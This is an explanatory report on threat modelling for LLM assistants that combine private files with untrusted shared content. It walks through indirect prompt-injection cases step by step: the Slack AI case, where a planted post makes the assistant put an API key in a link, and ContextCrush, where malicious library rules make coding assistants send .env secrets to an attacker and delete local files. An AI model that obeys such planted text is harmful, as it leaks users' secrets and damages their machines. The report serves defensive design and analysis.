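# Threat modelling for LLM applications that combine private data with untrusted shared content

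## Background: how the assistant works and what threat modelling asks

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. An LLM application combines such a model with ordinary software that supplies it with text and acts on its output. Examples include chatbots on company help pages and programming assistants inside code editors. Many of these applications now read both private data and shared content while producing a single answer. Private data includes a customer's files, support tickets and passwords. Shared content is material that people outside the user's circle of trust can write or alter, such as public web pages, community documentation and pools of tips from strangers.

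An assistant that reads only public pages has few secrets to leak, and a stranger has no easy way to attack one that reads only a user's own files. An assistant that reads both needs a threat model, which is a structured account of what a system protects, from whom, how it could fail and what its designers do about it. Writing one starts with understanding how the assistant works.

### From question to answer

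Most assistants that consult documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches documents relevant to a query and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. In the notation of *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia et al., 2025), a retriever $\mathcal{R}$ selects the few documents relevant to a query $q$ from a knowledge base $\mathcal{D} = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$, and a generator $\mathcal{G}$, typically an LLM, writes the response $y$.

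The application turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user types a query, the application embeds that too. The retriever then compares the query's embedding with the stored ones, gives every document a similarity score, and returns the $k$ documents that score highest, where $k$ is usually a small number:

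$$\mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto D_q = \{d_1, \dots, d_k\}$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and a developer's question about why a program fails to start has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The knowledge base holds a colleague's note at (1, 0), a stranger's tip at (0.6, 0.8) and a holiday rota at (−0.6, 0.8). A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors of length one, like these, it equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The tip scores 0.96, the note 0.80 and the rota 0. With $k = 2$, the retriever returns the tip and then the note.

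The basic retriever ranks documents by content alone, regardless of who wrote them or who may read them, though designers can add checks for both. This matters because $\mathcal{D}$, as Arzanipour and colleagues define it, mixes public and private material. Their examples put Wikipedia and Reddit in the same set as a hospital's patient records and staff notes.

Once the retriever has done its work, the application joins the query and the documents into an augmented query $q' = (q, D_q)$, and the model produces $y = \mathcal{G}(q')$. In a real product the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation go in as well. All of it ends up in the context window, the single sequence of text the model reads when it produces an answer or action. From there the model works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before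 it:

$$p(y \mid q') = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})$$

Any part of $q'$ can shift those probabilities, whichever document it came from.

Many assistants also use tools. The developer gives the model descriptions of a set of operations, such as fetching a web page or opening a support ticket. To use one, the model outputs text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the operation and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues. This loop may run many times before the user sees an answer. A fetched page therefore enters the same context window as everything else, and a few tokens of output can cause the software to send a message or change a record.

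### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", which stuck, and traced the weakness to developers' practice of pasting the user's text after their own instruction and sending the model both as one string.

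Web developers had already faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where a visitor types part of a database command into a form and careless software runs it. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped LLMs could similarly take instructions in one slot and data in another. One GPT-3 model already had two such slots, but injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on current architectures.

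A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, but an LLM processes instructions and data in the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He concludes that designers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should plan to limit the damage.

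Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text. In many such cases the attacker is the user, and the victim, if there is one, is the company that runs the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in content the model reads, and that text makes the model act for the attacker. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's assistant, only a place to write text that the assistant will later read.

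Greshake and colleagues catalogued places where an attacker can plant instructions for an assistant, including web pages promoted in search results, code repositories or documentation that the assistant retrieves, and emails sent to a mailbox it processes. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. In Bing's browser sidebar, text on a page could steer the model even when the human reader couldn't see it. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) describes a harmless example from the website of Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling consultant, where a hidden comment asks any LLM summarising the page to recommend his firm's courses.

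Current models receive text wrapped in role tags, which mark each stretch as the developer's instructions, the user's words or the output of a tool. Developers train models to give these roles different authority, so that a model should use tool output as information but never follow it as an instruction. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how well this works in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained small classifiers, which they call role probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the probes could learn only the differences the tags produced.

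They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On average, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text affected the result more than the tags did. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the probes measured the least confusion about roles, compared with 70% where they measured the most.

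The same paper also has evidence that training clearly has some effect. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, it succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model they tested except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. But they attribute the gain largely to memorised attack patterns, and point to tests in which human attackers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a model's low failure rate on familiar attacks is a poor guide to its failure rate on new ones.

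Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the question with a theorem. Take a piece of the model's internal state and try to tell whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

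TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two populations of states are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong one time in a hundred, and only a TV of exactly 1 eliminates the error. Pant and colleagues add that no finite amount of training can guarantee a model's behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that no defence purely inside such a model can guarantee that control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, are immune to manipulation.

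How much this proves depends on the overlap. Single-token embeddings obviously overlap, since "the" has the same embedding in an instruction and in a web page. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the deeper states that drive decisions also overlap, though the probe results make this plausible. The theorem also gives no failure rate for any actual model. Even a low average failure rate would be only partly reassuring, because attackers do not pick their text at random.

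Pant and colleagues exclude three kinds of system from their theorem: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose internal wiring blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides which tool calls may go ahead. An application designer who rents a model can still build the third kind. Delimiters and written warnings do not qualify for exclusion; *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering practice, not as a hard security boundary.

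### Four questions, a diagram and a checklist

If a designer can't rely on the model to enforce a boundary, the analysis has to cover the whole system around it. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises threat modelling around four plain questions and defends their exact wording.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers it to "What are we building?", which brings in every existing part of the system and reopens old decisions. The second, "What can go wrong?", is phrased so that people can answer without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", deliberately avoids the word "fix", because a team can reduce a risk, remove the feature that creates it, transfer the risk to someone else or accept it. These options matter for prompt injection because it has no complete fix.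 David C advises that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the team found the problems that mattered and whether the effort was worth it.

Teams usually answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) lists its elements as processes, data stores, external entities that interact with the system, and the data flows between them. For threat modelling, analysts also draw trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties with different rights. Shostack's 2026 paper argues that these diagrams need no new symbols for LLM components. A context window is another place where flows meet, although unusually many meet there.

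For the second question the best-known aid is STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, wrote for Microsoft's product teams. Its six letters stand for:

- Spoofing: someone poses as another user or system.
- Tampering: someone changes data or code without the right to do so.
- Repudiation: someone acts and can later deny it, because no record proves otherwise.
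- Information disclosure: private data reaches someone not entitled to it.
- Denial of service: someone makes the system unavailable or unusable.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains more rights than the system should give them.

The categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that they are not a rigorous classification, since an attacker who gains extra privileges may well use them to tamper with data. They are more useful for thinking of threats than for sorting them, and there is some disagreement about how well they apply to LLM systems.

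Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is a potential event with an undesirable effect, a vulnerability is the characteristic that makes it possible, and an attack is an action that exploits the vulnerability. For an assistant that holds a password, the threat is that the password reaches a stranger. The missing boundary inside the model is a vulnerability, and planting text on a page the assistant will read is an attack. Two entries in the 1999 document almost describe such an assistant. One, under elevation of privilege, is untrusted data that runs as code inside a trusted process. The other, under information disclosure, is a client that draws data from several locations and lets information from one become available to another.

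### The example assistant

This report applies the questions to an invented assistant that helps with programming and customer support. Two companies use it, Firm A and Firm B. Each is a tenant, a customer of the service whose data must stay separate from other customers' data. For Firm A, the assistant has five sources, labelled S, and five exits, labelled E. An exit is any channel by which information can leave the assistant and reach someone else.

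| Label | What it is |
|---|---|
| S1 | The user's prompt |
| S2 | The user's private files, one of which holds an API key |
| S3 | Firm A's internal notes |
| S4 | A public commons of tips, to which any account holder may propose additions |
| S5 | Web pages |
| E1 | Answers shown to the user, with links and images |
| E2 | Web requests |
| E3 | Proposals to the commons |
| E4 | Writes to Firm A's notes and tickets |
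| E5 | Logs |

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid or restricted service, so anyone who holds it can act as its owner. A commons is a pool of shared content that many contributors can add to and many tenants read. Firm B reads the same commons as Firm A and has its own private files and notes, which Firm A must never see. In the notation of Arzanipour and colleagues, S1 supplies the query $q$, and S2, S3 and S4 together make up $\mathcal{D}$. The file with the API key and a stranger's tip are both just documents $d_i$.

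A single routine job can use many of these sources and exits. A developer at Firm A asks why a deployment has started to fail (S1). The retriever returns a configuration file (S2), a colleague's note on the last outage (S3) and a tip about the error message (S4). The model outputs a request for the software vendor's status page (E2), and the page comes back as S5. The developer reads an explanation with a link to the vendor's instructions (E1). The assistant then records the cause in a ticket (E4) and drafts a tip for other people with the same error (E3). The service also logs the exchange (E5). David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. A log that complete would also contain whatever was in the configuration file. Two of the exits feed back into sources. What the assistant writes to Firm A's notes may later appear in S3,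 and a proposed tip, if accepted, becomes part of S4 for Firm B as well.

Real products are starting to use this design. In 2026 Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, launched a hosted store where programming agents keep what they have learned from earlier tasks. According to the launch announcement, *cq exchange*, each user gets a private namespace, which agents can query alongside a public "Global Commons". At launch only Mozilla.ai could add to the commons, but it was working on a way for outsiders to nominate entries and reviewers to check them, and it planned separate private spaces for organisations. The example assistant already has both features, and anyone with an account can propose entries to its commons.

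## Trust boundaries: who can write what the model reads

The example assistant now has five sources, five exits and a context window where the flows meet, but no trust boundaries yet. An engineer used to ordinary web software would probably draw them around the company's servers, at the login page and between Firm A and Firm B. Those are all worth drawing, but planted text can cross every one of them without breaking a rule.

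### What counts as a trust boundary

Security engineers call the parties with different rights that meet at a trust boundary "principals". A principal can be a person, a company or a program acting for either. Practitioners still disagree about how to define the boundary. The shortest definition in the forum thread *What makes trust boundaries a challenging concept?* is that a boundary is where principals can interact. Other contributors put it where some level of trust stops, or where identity, ownership or access policy changes. One suggested listing who can read and write each part of a system, then who should, and revising until the two lists agree. That advice suits an assistant well because the people who can supply text to the model usually far outnumber those its designers had in mind.

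The new edition of Adam Shostack's threat-modelling textbook says "boundaries" instead of "trust boundaries" because the word "trust" badly confuses some learners. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* explains the change and notes that engineers use "boundary" for a conceptual location, for the policy that should hold there, and for the technical system that enforces it. An LLM application can have the location and the policy without the enforcement. Its designers know exactly where a stranger's text begins in the context window and can state that the model should treat it only as information, but no part of the model reliably enforces that policy.

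Microsoft has a stricter term, "security boundary". Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes a definition of it as a wall that code and data can't pass unless a security policy authorises it. By that standard, there are no security boundaries inside a context window, but there are still trust boundaries. The analyst should draw these even where nothing enforces them, because those are the places where the design needs protection from outside the model. MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses describes a trust boundary violation as mixing trusted and untrusted data in the same data structure or message. An assistant that uses RAG does this by design whenever a query retrieves both a private file and a public tip.

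### Perimeters, logins and tenants

A network perimeter, which separates the machines an organisation controls from everyone else's, is one kind of trust boundary. A list from Tufts also includes service interfaces, separate processes on one computer, virtual machines and containers. Companies sometimes say "trust boundary" when they mean only the perimeter. Slack, the workplace messaging service, told developers that it ran its language models inside its own private cloud so that customer data would not leave "the Slack trust boundary". This protects the data from being seen by a model supplier, but it does not limit who can write the messages the model reads, since a stranger's text is inside the perimeter as soon as the retriever fetches it.

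A login check establishes who is making a request and what that person may do. When a developer at Firm A asks the example assistant a question, the check covers the developer. The author of a tip in the commons (S4) may have logged in months earlier, under their own name, and posted it as any account holder is allowed to. Both logins were proper, but no check compares the two people's rights when the model reads their texts together.

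A tenant boundary needs its own mechanism. AWS's *Multi-tenant SaaS authorization and API access control* points out that a user can pass both authentication and authorisation and still reach another tenant's data. For the example assistant, tenant isolation stops Firm B from querying Firm A's notes. It doesn't cover the commons, which exists so that tenants can read each other's contributions, and it doesn't separate Firm A's employees from one another.

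### Three questions for every source

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls the pipeline that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary" and puts mapping the entry points of untrusted data first. A simple way to map them is to ask who can write to each source, who may read it, and who vouches for it, meaning who has checked the content and is answerable if it is wrong. The analyst then draws a boundary wherever any of the answers changes. The answers for the example assistant are as follows.

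| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: user's prompt | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | The user | The user |
| S2: private files | The user, and anyone who sends or shares a file with the user | The user | The user, for files they wrote; often nobody, for files they received |
| S3: Firm A's notes | Firm A's staff, and the assistant through E4 | Firm A's staff | Firm A, for what its staff wrote |
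| S4: commons | Any account holder whose proposal gets in | Every tenant | Reviewers, for whatever they checked |
| S5: web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Anyone | At most the site's owner |

Most of the boundaries fall between rows. Between S2 and S3 the readers change from one person to a whole firm, and between S3 and S4 the writers change from a firm's staff to anyone with an account. Other boundaries fall within a single source. A folder of private files holds things the user wrote and things that other people sent. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk drawing on NVIDIA's work testing and securing dozens of LLM systems, Harang (2024) described an attacker who shared a malicious Google document with a victim without any notification. The victim's assistant then treated it like any other document the victim could read. Harang suggested limiting searches to documents the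 user or the user's organisation owns, which would add the missing boundary within S2.

The reader column is also less reliable than it looks. Harang explains that people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions, while RAG systems are very good at search, so an assistant will find the salary spreadsheet that someone left open to the whole company. An analyst should fill in the column from the actual permissions, then ask whether anyone intended them.

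Vouching covers only what the reviewer looked at. Someone who approves tips for the commons may run the suggested command, find that it fixes the error and accept the tip. That is good evidence that the command works, but the rest of the text could still steer a model, particularly if part of it is invisible on the reviewer's screen.

Each retrieved document can also add to the set of people who could have written part of the context window and shrink the set of people entitled to read all of it. When the developer asks about the failed deployment and the assistant reads all five sources, anyone on the internet could have written part of the context window, and only that developer is entitled to read all of it. A later section turns these two sets into labels that software can check.

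### The confused deputy

A stranger's text and a user's file can share a context window without any access check failing. Security engineers have called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler stored statistics there about which language features people used, so the operators gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

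The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, for a purpose unrelated to the user's request, but the user did not. The compiler also had no way to specify which of its two authorities it was using for which file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need an update for each new one. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

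Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output must hand over a capability for the destination. Users outside the billing department have no capability for the billing file, so they can't request that output be written there.

Suppose someone has planted text in a tip in S4, and a developer's question causes the assistant to retrieve that tip together with the configuration file that holds the API key. The retriever allows this because the developer may read the configuration file and everyone may read the tip. The assistant may also show its user links, so it follows the planted text and writes an answer containing a link to the tip author's website, with the key in the address. When the developer clicks the link, the key is sent to that website. The tip's author could not open the configuration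 file, but gets the key because the assistant read the file with the developer's permissions.

A common safeguard is to limit the assistant to the user's own permissions. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk by a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler (2025) recommends sending all of the assistant's operations through the user's session to prevent what he calls a "model-powered confused deputy". Slack adopted a similar principle for its AI features, which operate only on data the user can already see. These measures stop users from using rights that only the assistant has, as the Tymshare user did, but they do not stop a stranger from using the user's rights through the assistant, because the session and permissions are correct in that case.

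Capabilities would only partly help here. At Tymshare the file name arrived as a separate input, so engineers could attach an authority to it. In an LLM every output token depends on the whole context window, so no particular token can be attributed to the tip's author. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike the classical kind, which engineers can repair. He recommends that a model drop to a party's privileges when it processes that party's information, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the example assistant followed this rule strictly, it would lose access to S2 after reading a stranger's tip. Answering the developer's question requires both the file and the tip, so the designer would have to split the job into separate steps or give up one of the sources.

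### Where to put the model in the diagram

Analysts disagree about which side of the trust boundary the model itself belongs on. The choice decides which flows get a check.

Slack's description of its private cloud places the model inside the trust boundary, as one more component of the service. This is sensible if the main worry is that a model supplier will keep customers' messages or train on them. But components inside the boundary are normally trusted. On such a diagram, the model's output reaches the user's screen or a tool without crossing any line that would prompt a check, even though strangers may have influenced it.

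NCC Group's earlier paper, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), goes to the other extreme. It argues that designers should consider language models potential threat actors and deny them any asset they wouldn't give to an attacker. Brauchler turned this into an exercise: replace every model in the design with an attacker and see what the attacker could do. In the example assistant, the attacker would hold the API key, Firm A's notes and at least three ways to send them out. The exercise is a quick way to find the worst case, but the design rule comes close to forbidding the product, because nobody would give an attacker the private files that make the assistant useful.

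Brauchler's 2025 talk offers a more precise version in which the model counts as an attacker only once it has received untrusted data. Its general principle is that we can trust an LLM exactly as much as its least trusted input. In one example, a shopping assistant can check the weather and buy things. A user asks for the forecast, and the weather service returns one that includes an instruction to order a hundred copies of a book. Only the user and the developers had influenced the model before the forecast arrived, but now the weather service has too, and the model can still use the purchasing tool.

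Harang gives the model its own security boundary because anyone who provides input can influence the output, and because the model makes random errors and then builds on them, so the output needs checking even when nobody is attacking. He allows the model to read private data but treats everything it produces as attacker-controllable, and says each tool the model calls should be as robust as a service that faces the open internet.

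A 2023 diagram from the AI Village, a community of hackers and security researchers, shows three trust boundaries around the model. The diagram, in GTKlondike's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, separates the model from outside sources of text, the functions it can call and private data stores. The boundary with outside sources applies in both directions, because input can be used to attack the model and output can be used to attack users. GTKlondike advises treating the model's access to private data like a typical user's and enforcing permissions at the data stores, since the model can't enforce them itself.

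The diagram groups users, websites and emails together as external prompt sources, all on the same side of one trust boundary. That works for direct prompt injection, where the user is the suspect. But the kind of assistant described here is also exposed to indirect injection, which requires a boundary between the user and the website's author that the diagram lacks. Permissions modelled on a typical user's don't create that boundary either, because the typical user is allowed to read the stolen file.

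For an assistant with both private and shared sources, a separate boundary around the model is the most workable choice, provided the analyst also draws boundaries between the sources and adjusts the model's level of trust according to what it has read. The model should have more freedom when it has read only S1 and the user's own files than when it has also read a page from S5. However, the example assistant will retrieve a tip or a web page for most useful questions, so under Brauchler's principle it will usually operate at the lowest level of trust.

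### Slack AI: an attacker inside the tenant

Slack organises each customer's messages into a workspace with public and private channels. Slack AI lets members ask questions about them. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which the security company of that name published in August 2024, describes how one member could obtain another's secrets:

1. A user keeps an API key in a private channel of which they are the only member.
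2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, joins it alone and posts an instruction to the model there.
3. The user asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches the user's private channels and every public channel, including ones the user never joined, so the key and the instruction enter the same context window.
4. The answer looks like an error message and contains a link inviting the user to log in again. The link leads to the attacker's website, and its address includes the key.
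5. The user clicks, and the attacker reads the key in the website's logs.

The attacker never sees the private channel and doesn't need to know what is in it. The victim would also have struggled to work out what had happened, because Slack AI cited only the victim's own private channel and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, where the planted text produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's citations were somewhat random.

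PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It explained that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, whether or not they have joined them, and said, "This is intended behavior." Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took this as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. Slack had correctly described who may read a public channel, but the attack depended on who could write to one.

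PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an existing account in the workspace could phish users for certain data. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The statement does not explain how the patch works. A spokesperson gave a similar account in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, describing an attacker who uses a phishing link to trick a colleague into sharing data.

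The attacker needed an account, and the victim had to ask a question that retrieved both messages and then click. But the circumstances were less restrictive than "very limited" suggests. The test query also retrieved other messages about API keys, which PromptArmor took as a sign that an attacker might not have to name a particular secret. Even the account might not be necessary. On the day of the report, Slack AI began to include uploaded files in its answers, so a member might download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack in good faith. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change and did not try this route, but considered it highly likely to work.

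"Phishing" is also an odd description of the main attack, because the company's own assistant wrote the link, in reply to the victim's question, with the secret already in it. In ordinary phishing, a stranger sends the link and the victim types in a password.

The whole attack took place inside one tenant, on Slack's servers, between two properly logged-in users. The boundary that mattered was between a channel only the user could write to and one that any member could create. Slack now describes multi-layered guardrails for its AI features, in addition to its earlier commitment that they work only with data the member can access.

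### ContextCrush: a stranger behind a trusted server

The attacker in the Slack AI case was a member of the victim's organisation, but ContextCrush, a flaw that the security company Noma reported in February 2026, required no connection with the victim.

Programming assistants often give out-of-date advice about software libraries. Upstash's Context7 service gives assistants such as Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf current documentation through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the server had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads.

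Context7's Custom Rules feature let a library's maintainer add instructions to help assistants interpret its documentation. The server passed these instructions to assistants unchanged. An attacker could use a GitHub account to register a new library and write malicious rules for it. When a developer's assistant looked up the library, it received the rules with the documentation and could act on them with whatever permissions it had on the developer's machine.

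In Noma's demonstration, the planted rules directed an assistant to find .env files, where developers commonly keep passwords and API keys, and send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled. The assistant then deleted local files under the pretext of cleaning up. Unlike the Slack attack, this one didn't depend on a click, because the assistant could read files and send data by itself. The developer only had to ask an ordinary question about a library. The next section compares these ways of sending data out with those in other incidents, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

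Upstash began work on a fix the day after the 18 February report and released it on 23 February. The fix sanitises the rules and adds further safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence of real attacks. Sanitising should make the attack harder, but it can't rule it out because, as Brauchler said in a 2025 talk, "Natural language input cannot be sanitized". An instruction to collect environment files can be worded in endless ways, and some of them will look like legitimate advice about configuring a library.

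The flaw received its CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, only in August, almost six months after the fix. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, was published on 18 August and covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, the advisory behind the entry, credits Noma's Eli Ainhorn and classifies the weakness as improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting. VulnCheck scored the severity at 6.4 out of 10, or medium, whereas Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical.

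The breakdown of VulnCheck's score helps explain the gap. The scoring system rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to connected systems. VulnCheck recorded no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability for Context7 itself, and a high loss of all three for the systems downstream. The server worked as designed and the damage occurred on developers' machines, so a security team that reviewed only its own server could have found nothing wrong.

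### Trust attaches to the author

Developers who installed Context7 had reason to trust Upstash, which ran the server. But Upstash passed on rules that others had written, without filtering them, and anyone with a GitHub account could write them. The quality signals on display did not show that the rules were safe. Noma warned that attackers can manipulate GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores, and even an accurate popularity ranking would only measure how many people use a library.

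Developers often look up a library to decide whether to install it. An assistant that follows instructions in the library's documentation gives the author access to the developer's machine before the developer has made that decision. Reading the documentation arguably adds less risk once the developer has chosen and installed the library, because they already run the same author's code.

In both incidents the system trusted text as much as it trusted the place the text came from. Slack AI put an attacker's post beside the user's own messages because both were in the same workspace, and Context7 delivered a stranger's rules with the same trust as a well-known server. It is safer to base trust in each passage on who wrote it, and to raise that trust only as far as an identifiable reviewer has checked the text. Tips in the example assistant's commons then count as strangers' text, even though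 the service's own retriever delivers them and Firm A pays for the service.

Authorship is harder to track than location. A trustworthy colleague can paste a malicious paragraph into S3 without noticing, and an attacker can take over a colleague's account. The most persistent problem comes from what the assistant writes. For example, it might read the vendor's status page (S5) and then state the cause of the failure in a ticket (E4). The ticket is stored with Firm A's own records under the assistant's name, but whoever wrote the status page is partly its author. If the system lists only the assistant as the author, the next employee whose question retrieves the ticket will receive a stranger's words presented as an internal note.

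## Data flows: how planted text can reach private data and carry it out

A data flow is a path by which information moves from a source, through the model or a tool, to a destination. It is dangerous when attacker-written text and private data share a context window and the assistant can still send data somewhere the attacker can see. An attacker who plants text in an internal ticket, for example, needs both conditions to steal data.

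The trifecta in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing the data over.

The definition above is slightly stricter than a list of three capabilities because it also requires that the assistant can send data out after reading it, and that the attacker can see what was sent. If the example assistant fetched every web page it needed and lost its web access before opening the user's files, it would have had all three capabilities during the job, but it couldn't have used web requests (E2) to send out the contents of those files. Copying the API key into a log that the attacker can't read would be bad practice, but the attacker would gain nothing from it.

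### Listing the paths

The definition turns into a search over the data-flow diagram. Let $U$ be the set of untrusted sources, $P$ the private sources and $X$ the exits. The candidate paths are all the triples

$$(u, p, x) \in U \times P \times X$$

The analyst lists every triple of untrusted text $u$, private data $p$ and outbound channel $x$. A triple is struck out only if the design guarantees that $u$ and $p$ never share a context window, that $x$ is closed whenever they do, or that the author of $u$ can't observe $x$.

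Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, automated a similar search, which it calls "toxic flow analysis". Its software builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. The software labels each tool by how trustworthy and sensitive its data is and whether the tool could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would break a security rule. The group argues that analysts must consider every combination of tools, because an agent chooses its sequence of tools while it runs. Ten tools have 1,024 combinations. Checking triples makes this more manageable, because any larger combination that contains a dangerous triple is also dangerous. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agent systems.

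For Firm A, the example assistant has two obviously untrusted sources, the commons (S4) and web pages (S5), and two private stores, the user's files (S2) and Firm A's notes (S3). With five exits, that makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 candidate flows, four for each exit. The routine job of explaining a failed deployment can bring all four sources into the same context window, so which candidates remain depends on the exits.

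| Exit | Who can observe what leaves | Result for its four paths |
|---|---|---|
| E1: answers with links and images | The user, and the owner of any server that a link or image points to | All survive |
| E2: web requests | The owner of any server the assistant contacts | All survive |
| E3: proposals to the commons | Every tenant, once a proposal gets in | All survive, though a reviewer may catch some |
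| E4: writes to notes and tickets | Firm A's staff | Struck out, if no outsider can read them |
| E5: logs | The service's operators | Struck out, if nobody else can read them |

Twelve paths remain possible. The other eight are ruled out only under conditions that somebody has to check. This is a support assistant, and if Firm A's customers can see replies on their tickets, all four E4 paths become possible again. Two of those four also become possible if the attacker works at Firm A, because a ticket could then show them a colleague's API key. The other two, which start from S3, would give that employee only what they can already read.

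The count of twenty is also too low, because strangers can send files to the user, which makes S2 an untrusted source as well as a private one. Adding S2 to $U$ creates ten more candidates, and six of them remain after applying the same reasoning.

### When a path is only unlikely

A data path still belongs in the threat model even if a filter catches most attacks on it. Willison notes that vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, but that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

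Asking the user to approve each risky step is weaker still, at least when the requests come often. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test with 1,053 paid participants using its programming agent, Claude Code. Partway through the session, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced a routine one. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that only 13.6% of participants refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which spares users most of these requests, would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

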